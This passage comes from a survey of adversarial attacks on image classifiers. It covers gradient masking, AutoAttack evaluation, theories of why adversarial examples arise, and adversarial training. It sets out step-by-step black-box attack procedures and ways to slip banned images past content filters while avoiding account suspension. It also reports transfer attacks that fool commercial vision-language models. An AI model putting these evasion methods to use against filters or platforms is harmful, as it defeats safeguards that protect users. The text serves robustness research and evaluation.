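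Distillation increased the average L2 size of their perturbations on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but all of their attacks still succeeded. Rounding was not the full explanation, because FGSM still failed after they divided the scores by 100 again, and they could not say why.

Goodfellow calls this kind of failure gradient masking. The defence removes the gradient that the attacker would follow but leaves the decision boundary as insecure as before. Adversarial examples made for another model may still work, because the attacker can make them without the defended model's gradient.

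### Why evaluators combine attacks

A tester might avoid these failures by adjusting the attack to each defence, but the result would then depend on the tester's skill and effort. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that was reliable without such adjustment. They identified two common reasons why PGD fails, a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss, and built a version called Auto-PGD to deal with the step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

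Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each image:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** uses the standard loss.
- **Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss** divides the correct label's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defence cannot hide the gradient that way.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
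- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the model's scores but no gradients.

An image counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 models from published papers and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that of an attack that needs far more computation.

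The individual attacks often gave different results for the same defence. Three of the CIFAR-10 defences, by Pang and colleagues (2020), Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020), each withstood at least one attack but not the combination. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly.

| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
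|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Pang's model has no robustness at this budget, although it would look like the most robust of the three if judged by cross-entropy alone. Xiao's model kept its clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB. Its accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under any single one because different attacks succeeded on different images.

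AutoAttack can miss errors too, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate, which is lower when another attack has found more errors. A mathematical proof can limit how many errors AutoAttack could have missed. For one digit classifier in Croce and Hein's test, accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true accuracy under attack lies between the two. Most of the models they tested had no such proof.

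Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack also measures robustness at only one budget. They instead combine minimum-norm attacks, which, like Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For each image, they keep the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The image counts as correctly classified for any ε below the size of that perturbation, so they can plot robust accuracy against ε. They choose the attacks by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that gives the most improvement per query (one forward or backward pass through the model).

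Under the L2 norm, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under L∞, it did so on 10 of the 13. Moving the perturbation budget ε away from the leaderboard's usual value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

These curves are still upper bounds, because the smallest perturbation that an attack finds may be larger than the smallest one that exists. Scionis and colleagues score each combination by how close it comes to the best result from their whole pool of attacks, so a perfect score would not rule out an error that every attack in the pool had missed.

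Shirian and colleagues report that an L1 attack on one ImageNet classifier succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap on individual values, and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some that cause errors.

### Linearity as an explanation

An attacker doesn't need to know why the errors exist, but the reason affects which defences are worth trying. Early explanations were extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, which might leave small pockets of error scattered between the training points. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed the errors to networks being too linear.

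If adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, one crude step should rarely find them, and separately trained models should have them in different places. On the linear account, almost any large enough step in the right direction should work, and models that learn similar weights should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the FGSM direction and found that the model's scores changed nearly linearly, with the same wrong answer over a wide range. They also compared a deep network's mistakes with those of two other models, counting only inputs that both models in each comparison got wrong. A simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, while a much less linear model, which is confident only near patterns it has stored, did so 54.3% of the time.

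A group of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the digits designed to fool the whole group. If the errors were quirks of individual networks, averaging the networks should have removed them.

But linearity cannot be the whole explanation. If the loss were linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and taking more steps would not help. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, PGD lowered accuracy by 10 points more than FGSM did. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which would have made a linear model more accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that models share.

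The linear account explains how a model can add up thousands of faint signals, but not why training gave weight to signals that people cannot see.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those signals help the model classify ordinary images. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, even one a person would not notice.

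Here, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each input, within the budget, to make y · f as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can use it to mislead the model.

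If this account is right, a network should be able to learn to classify ordinary images from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by relabelling a training set. For each image, they chose a target label, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label, and stored the altered image under it. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although a person would still clearly see a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images, and it achieved good accuracy on unaltered images with the correct labels.

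A person who learned from the same pictures would have learned the wrong labels. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify real cats. In one version of the experiment, the target class depended on the original class, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then have misclassified real dogs, which makes it hard to argue that visible features explain the result.

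They also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and trained a new network on it without any attacks. The new network was accurate and had some robustness. When they built the set from a non-robust network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since both models are likely to learn the same predictive patterns.

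Other researchers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many are small parts of features people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless regularities in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are truly useful. If they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

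The relabelling experiment shows that useful non-robust features cause some adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them. In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features and from which a new network cannot learn anything about real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

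### Ordinary errors in high dimensions

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on special features, is that inputs have so many dimensions that if a model makes any ordinary errors, most inputs must lie close to one. The best-known version, adversarial spheres, uses a synthetic task in which the model must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. This is the dataset mentioned earlier, on which errors were extremely rare but attackers could still find them.

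The reason is geometric. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so in high dimensions almost every point lies very close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as "up". If the model's errors fill a cap at the top that covers 1% of the sphere, the edge of the cap is only about 2.33/√n above the equator. For n = 150,528, this is 0.006, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. Of all shapes covering 1% of the sphere, a cap is on average the farthest from a random point, so errors spread out in any other way would be even closer.

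Better accuracy gives surprisingly little protection. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million moves the edge of the cap only from 0.006 to about 0.014. On this account, an attacker has to make a large change only if the model makes almost no errors.

But real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the calculation gives no distance for them. Results on digits suggest that ordinary networks are more fragile than geometry requires. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% accurate after FGSM. The network they trained on attacked inputs was 98.8% accurate on clean digits, 95.6% after FGSM and 89.3% after their strongest PGD attack. If the clean error rate determined how close the errors were, the second network should have been slightly easier to attack. The geometry also does not predict that a network could learn to recognize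 real cats from perturbed images of dogs.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with 20 neurons can store only 20 features if their directions are all at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from most inputs, so a network can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it.

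On ordinary inputs, few features are active and the interference stays small enough for the network to suppress. An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, each by a tiny amount. If feature i overlaps with the target feature by eᵢ and the attacker activates it by aᵢ, the target receives the sum of all the products aᵢeᵢ. This sum has the same form as the one in the worked example, but it is over features inside the network instead of pixels.

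Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They could measure superposition exactly in these networks and increase it by making the features rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs also reduced superposition, so the effect ran in both directions, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

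In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether resistance to attacks affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to control superposition in such a network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. This should be harder when there is more superposition. The autoencoder did better on versions of ResNet18 that others had trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation, but there may be one.

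They believe that superposition could explain every known property of adversarial examples, including the relabelling result, since the perturbations would activate combinations of features that the network uses. But their own data show that other factors matter too, because some of the small networks trained on attacked inputs were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Superposition may make deep networks more vulnerable, but a model can be just as easy to fool without it. The linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, yet FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

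## Finding a perturbation without seeing inside the model

An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient for PGD. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the parameters private, so outsiders can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, they search for an adversarial example using another model and then submit it to the target model. They can also search on the target model itself by querying it many times. This kind of attack is score-based if the model returns a score for every label and decision-based if it returns only the top label.

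### Searching on a substitute

Transfer works because separately trained models tend to learn the same predictive patterns. Some attackers train a substitute model on the target's outputs, while others use several existing models as substitutes and never query the target. In one case listed by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy on its outputs and applying what they learned to the real system.

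Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones, which must produce the same wrong answer in a model the attacker has never seen. Commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text, are the hardest current targets. *Grounding-Driven Attack* finds that direct transfer to them is less effective because they differ more from the available substitute models.

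*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results of this kind. The attacker alters a source picture so that a model describes it as if it were a chosen target picture. The substitutes are five open models: three versions of CLIP, plus DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B. Each contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into one list of numbers for the whole image and one for each small patch. The attacker looks for a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 16/255 that brings the altered picture's numbers close to the target's in all five encoders.

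The search takes 300 steps of size 1/255. At each step the attacker makes five copies of the altered picture, with random colour shifts and brightness between a quarter and four times the original, and averages the gradients over them so that the perturbation does not depend on how one encoder handles light and colour. The attack also groups each picture's patches into ten clusters and matches each cluster to similar ones in the target, giving less weight to clusters with no good match. In a test on 100 picture pairs and six commercial models, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, and to 69.2% without the patch matching.

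In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tried the attack on five newer commercial models, using 1,000 image pairs for each. They compared it with MPCAttack, an earlier method, with the same substitute models, budget and number of steps.

| Target model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
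| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The target model described the altered picture and the target picture in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. Chance matches seem to be rare, since the weakest attack in the main comparison had an average success rate of only 0.1% across six slightly older commercial models. But the measure covers only how a model describes a picture, and an attacker who wants a software agent to buy a product or follow a command needs more than a wrong description.

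Jia and colleagues also chose some of their settings by testing on the six older models, which gave them feedback that a pure transfer attacker would not have. Their attack averaged 75.0% on those six models and 66.7% on the five newer ones. MPCAttack's average fell too, from 58.9% to 45.2%, so the newer models are probably harder targets and tuning is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

One attack in the comparison on the six older models, AdvDiffVLM, was not limited to the 16/255 budget. It succeeded only 15.9% of the time, so an attack with a weak search can gain little from being allowed larger perturbations.

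### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns scores, the attacker can calculate the loss for any input and measure how it changes. Let eᵢ be a change of 1 in the i-th colour value and 0 everywhere else, and let h be a small number. The finite-difference estimate of the i-th entry of the gradient is

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

This takes two queries per colour value. The 224 × 224 colour image from earlier has 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries, and twenty steps of PGD take about six million. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the twenty steps would take about 56 hours for one picture.

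A cheaper method changes all the values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, measures the loss a short way along it in both directions, and repeats this for k directions:

g ≈ average of [L(x + h·uⱼ) − L(x − h·uⱼ)] / 2h · uⱼ, for j = 1, …, k.

The attacker averages the directions, weighting each by the change in loss it causes, so directions that lower the loss count negatively. With enough directions, the average points the same way as the gradient.

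A rough estimate of the gradient is enough to make progress. In n dimensions, a small step along an estimate from k random directions raises the loss by about √(k/n) times as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, when k is much smaller than n. With 100 directions and 150,528 values, the increase is about 2.6% as large, but the estimate takes 200 queries instead of 301,056, so each query yields about 39 times as much progress.

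The attacker can also reduce n by changing every 8 × 8 block of pixels together. The image then has only 2,352 values to search over, and the same 100 directions achieve about 21% of the best possible increase, though the best blockwise change may be weaker than the best change overall. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes other ways of shrinking the search, such as using only the directions in which ordinary images vary most.

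### Random changes without a gradient

Square Attack, the one attack in AutoAttack that uses no gradients, does not estimate one either. It relies on an observation about L∞ attacks: in successful perturbations, nearly every colour value has moved by the full ε, up or down. The attacker therefore only has to choose signs. The search runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
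2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a new random sign for each of its three colours.
3. Query the model. Keep the square if it reduced the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2 with smaller squares as the search goes on, and stop when the label changes.

On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Squares suit image networks because the first layer in many of these networks processes small square windows of neighbouring pixels, and a square contains more complete windows than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, rose from 73 to 339.

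They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, and allowed 10,000 queries per picture. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Model | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 31 | 1 |

These are untargeted attacks on undefended models, and they are now out of date. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients in fewer dimensions, needed an average of 727 queries against ResNet-50 and failed on 1.4% of the images.

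Square Attack sometimes finds errors that white-box attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it with an L2 budget of 2.5 on the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on L∞ attacks. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, while PGD with 100 random starts cut it only to 36.0%. This was another case of gradient masking, which weakened PGD but not Square Attack.

### Searching with labels alone

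Without the model's scores, an attacker learns nothing from most small changes to a correctly classified image, because the label stays the same. A decision-based attacker therefore starts with an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original.

Boundary Attack was the first method of this kind. At each step the attacker tries a random change that brings the image closer to the original, and keeps it only if the model still mislabels the image. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that the attack needed more than 100,000 queries on ImageNet to find very small perturbations reliably. Later attacks needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer queries.

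HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, learns from the rejected changes too:

1. Start with a mislabelled image. For an untargeted attack, mix random noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted attack, take any picture that the model gives the target label.
2. Draw a straight line from this image to the original, and find where the label changes by repeatedly halving the interval.
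3. At that point on the decision boundary, try about 100 tiny random changes. Add up the ones that leave the label wrong and subtract the ones that make it right.
4. Step in the resulting direction, halving the step until the label is wrong again.
5. Return to step 2, with more random changes each time.

Step 3 recovers the direction of the gradient from yes-or-no answers. Exactly on the boundary, a tiny change keeps the label wrong if the change points with the gradient and makes the label right if it points against the gradient. Far from the boundary, all 100 changes would give the same answer, so the attacker has to return to the boundary each time.

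Chen and colleagues measured how close the attacks' images came to the originals for a given number of queries. The figures below are median perturbation sizes for 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50 classifier.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted, L2 | HopSkipJump, untargeted, L2 | HopSkipJump, targeted, L2 | HopSkipJump, untargeted, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 | 0.057 |
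| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 | 0.007 |

For comparison, changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 12.2. Half of the untargeted HopSkipJump attacks found a smaller perturbation than that within 1,000 queries, but the targeted ones needed far more. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though they do not specify a model or norm budget for that figure.

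### Fewer queries for a looser limit

A decision-based search starts with an image the model already misclassifies, then uses queries to make it look more like the original. For a typical image, an attacker would need about 20,000 queries to reduce the L∞ change to 0.007, but only about 1,000 if a change of 0.057 were acceptable. An attacker who didn't need to preserve an original could submit the starting image without searching further.

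A payload constraint falls between these cases. Suppose an attacker wants to get a banned picture past a filter. The starting image passes the filter but does not show the banned content, so the attacker has to move it towards the original picture until people can recognise that content. This may happen long before the difference between the two images becomes invisible. Relaxing a stealth constraint helps the attacker in the same way, because an image that only has to look ordinary can stay much further from the original.

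Score-based attackers also try to limit their queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues left most minimum-norm attacks out of their comparison because those attacks need significantly more queries than attacks that only have to keep the perturbation within a fixed limit.

### What hiding the scores achieves

A service can stop returning scores and give only the label. On ResNet-50, Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries at ε = 0.05. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, still had a median perturbation slightly larger than 0.05 after 1,000 queries, so hiding the scores meant the attack needed roughly a hundred times as many queries. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different pictures and HopSkipJump sought the smallest change instead of stopping at a fixed size.

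Not every picture needs the extra queries. Against VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the pictures where the attack succeeded, before the attacker had used any scores. Transfer attacks do not need the target's scores either, and Jia and colleagues' results came from models that returned only text.

Attackers can also combine the methods. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared 29 query-based attacks and found that the best ones also used a substitute, whether or not the attacker could see the model's scores. The attacker uses the substitute to find promising directions and the queries to correct its mistakes. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that such comparisons count queries but leave out the computation needed to train a substitute, which is considerable for ImageNet models. The objection is weaker where someone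 has already published a suitable model.

### Paying for queries

Money, time or the number of accounts can limit how many queries an attacker makes. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand queries, HopSkipJump's 20,000 queries would cost $20, while twenty PGD steps with a finite difference for every colour value would cost about $6,000. At Google's 2019 rate limit, the 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes. Neither money nor time would stop a determined attacker with an efficient method. However, Chen and colleagues note that a service might recognise a burst of similar queries as fraud.

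The number of accounts limits an attacker much more when the platform penalizes flagged queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that a query the classifier flags as bad may lead to throttling or suspension. Salmani and colleagues give the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about five to ten violations. Roughly half the queries in an ordinary decision-based attack show the banned content clearly enough to be flagged. With a limit of ten violations, the attacker would lose an account after about 20 posts, so 1,000 queries would use up about 50 accounts.

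Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that make between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some of them make many more queries in total. Salmani and colleagues argue that the extra queries can outweigh the benefit of having fewer flagged. One such attack makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The attacker would use up 10 accounts on the flagged queries, but would need about 400 for the unflagged ones if they opened a new account each time the daily limit ran out.

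If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker can aim to minimise the total cost. When searching for the boundary, the attacker places each test 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the interval, so that most tests fall on the unflagged side. For c = 1,000, the usual method of halving the interval cost about 2.5 times as much as this search. The attacker also makes the small random changes from a point slightly inside the unflagged region, and gives the rare flagged answers more weight. Together, these two adjustments lowered the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

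Even with these savings, an attacker still needs hundreds of queries. A platform that banned accounts at the first violation, and made new ones hard to open, would make most query-based searches impractical. Transfer attacks would still be practical, because the attacker does all the searching on another model and risks an account only when submitting the finished image.

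## What a limit on perturbation size does and does not guarantee

A norm budget lets a tester copy the label of an original image to every image within ε of it. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. A program can check millions of altered images this way, but these images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs.

In the attacker's problem, the tester replaces y(x′), the correct label of the altered image, with y(x), the label of the original. This substitution is valid only if no perturbation δ within the budget changes the correct label, that is, if y(x + δ) = y(x) for every such δ.

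Many papers on defences also use the budget as a measure of stealth, but small perturbations can be easy to see and large ones can be hard to see.

### Norms and human perception

If an attacker applies the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier sideways to a 224 × 224 pixel picture that is black on the left half and white on the right, few people will notice. But the shift switches a column of 224 pixels between black and white, so 672 colour values move across their full range. The L∞ norm of this change is 1, about 32 times a budget of 8/255. Its L2 norm is √672, or about 25.9, more than twice the L2 norm of moving every value in the picture by 8/255.

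A larger ε would allow the shift, but also changes that anyone can see. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of pictures by Wang and Bovik that are all the same L2 distance from a reference picture, though some look almost identical to it and others look very different. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences, and no norm accounts for either.

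Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a starker example. They changed an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, once by replacing the bird with a pineapple and once by adding random noise. Both changes have an L2 size of 19, even though one puts a new object in the picture and the other only makes it grainy. The example shows that the L2 norm is a poor way to rank changes. It does not show that ordinary ImageNet tests use wrong labels, because both changes exceed the L2 budget of 3.0 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet.

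Attackers can choose how to spread the change even within one norm and one budget. In 18 combinations of L1 attack, model and dataset, Shirian and colleagues capped the change to any single colour value at 32/255 or lower and kept a median of 97% of the attack's success. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many values. On ImageNet, some of the capped perturbations also scored lower on LPIPS and DISTS, two measures that use neural networks to estimate how different two images look. They caution that a lower score does not prove that people cannot see the change.

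For any p of at least 1, the Lp norm of a perturbation δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ. Researchers mostly use p = 1, p = 2 or p = ∞, a choice that has little to do with vision. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2. They set each budget so that every attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal level, then measured how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were, since earlier work had linked both properties to visibility. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness, and the best value varied with the model and the dataset. This is indirect evidence about perception, because they measured properties of the perturbations and not what a viewer sees.

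### Changes inside the budget that alter the class

The assumption that a small perturbation preserves the correct label can fail whether or not anyone notices the change. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small perturbations that change what a picture shows but not the model's answer, and they call the resulting inputs invariance adversarial examples. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and some models still answer "3".

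Their search does not use the model at all. For a given digit, such as an 8, it works as follows:

1. Take training images of other digits, and rotate or shift each one slightly so that it lines up with the 8.
2. Keep the aligned image that is closest to the 8, for example a 3.
3. Compute the difference between the two, and group the changed pixels into clusters.
4. Apply only some of the clusters to the 8, so that it becomes a 3 with as few changes as possible.

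This version is for the L0 norm, and a similar one keeps the change within an L∞ budget. Tramèr and colleagues also made some examples by hand. They showed the results to people and counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Change to an MNIST digit | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
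| L∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One model tested on these images had a mathematical proof of robustness. For 87% of the test digits, the proof guaranteed that no L∞ perturbation up to 0.4 could change the model's original label. On the automated examples within that limit, the model's label matched the one people gave 60% of the time. On the handmade examples it matched 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it caused this disagreement because people gave 88% of the handmade images a new label, while the model had to keep the old one for most digits.

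Goodfellow's digit measurements support the same conclusion. The closest pair of different digits he found were 0.76 apart in L∞ distance. That is more than 0.4, but the image halfway between them is only 0.38 from each. A classifier can give that image only one label, so at ε = 0.4 every classifier fails the robustness test on at least one of the two digits.

Choosing a better ε does not solve the problem in general. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. If a defender trains for a budget larger than ε\*(x), the model has to keep the old label on an image whose class has changed. With a smaller budget, the model may still fail on larger changes that do not change the class, like the one-pixel shift. Tramèr and colleagues show that a distance that avoids this conflict by always putting images of the same class closer than images of other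 classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could classify a new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The conflict matters for security because an attacker could draw banned content into a permitted picture, and a filter might still classify the result as permitted. In the experiments on digits, the more robust a model was by the usual measure, the more often its labels differed from people's on these inputs. Even models that resisted only L∞ changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

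Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and its digits are unusually easy to redraw within a large budget. The 8/255 budget used for colour photographs is about a tenth of the 0.3 used for MNIST, so the problem should be smaller there, though later work on CIFAR-10 suggests it does not disappear.

### Training on attacked inputs

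Adversarial training is the defence behind most of the robust accuracy that researchers now report. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as one optimisation inside another. With θ for the model's parameters, the defender tries to

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

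The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, the defender alternates between the two:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the model's current parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, using the labels of the originals.
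4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the new parameters.

Training has to rerun the attack after each update because the update changes which perturbations work. A model trained only on a fixed set of attacked images could resist those and still fail on new ones. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Many defenders also use a version of the loss called TRADES, which lets them set the relative weight of clean and attacked images.

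Step 3 assumes that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. If step 2 has turned a cat into something that looks like a dog, the model is still trained to answer "cat". The procedure also does not prove that the model is robust, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so defenders measure robustness with AutoAttack.

### What the best models achieve

The standard public test for this defence uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The first three rows below come from late 2020, when RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed 45 defended models and one undefended model. The last row comes from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares RobustBench's models with undefended ones.

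| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of the 2020 leaderboard | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in Bunzel's comparison (Amini and colleagues) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in roughly the first three years and by about 9 in the next four. Bunzel's comparison appeared in July 2026, but its newest models date from 2024. Four of the defences on the 2020 leaderboard had robust accuracy below 2%, although their designers had published them as improvements.

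ImageNet is harder, and testers use half the perturbation budget, an L∞ norm of 4/255. The 30 defended models in Bunzel's comparison average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each, and the best model withstood the attack on 53.9% of the images. RobustBench lists more models, so its top score may be higher.

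Bunzel's main interest is how much a defence reduces accuracy on clean inputs, which papers on defences rarely state. They report the defended model's clean accuracy but not that of the same network without the defence. Bunzel looked up the undefended accuracy for 184 of 186 models.

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 |
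| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact network and used the figure for a related network. This matters most on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. Counting only exact matches there reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images to 13.96 points. On ImageNet every match is exact. Only two defended models did better on clean images than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

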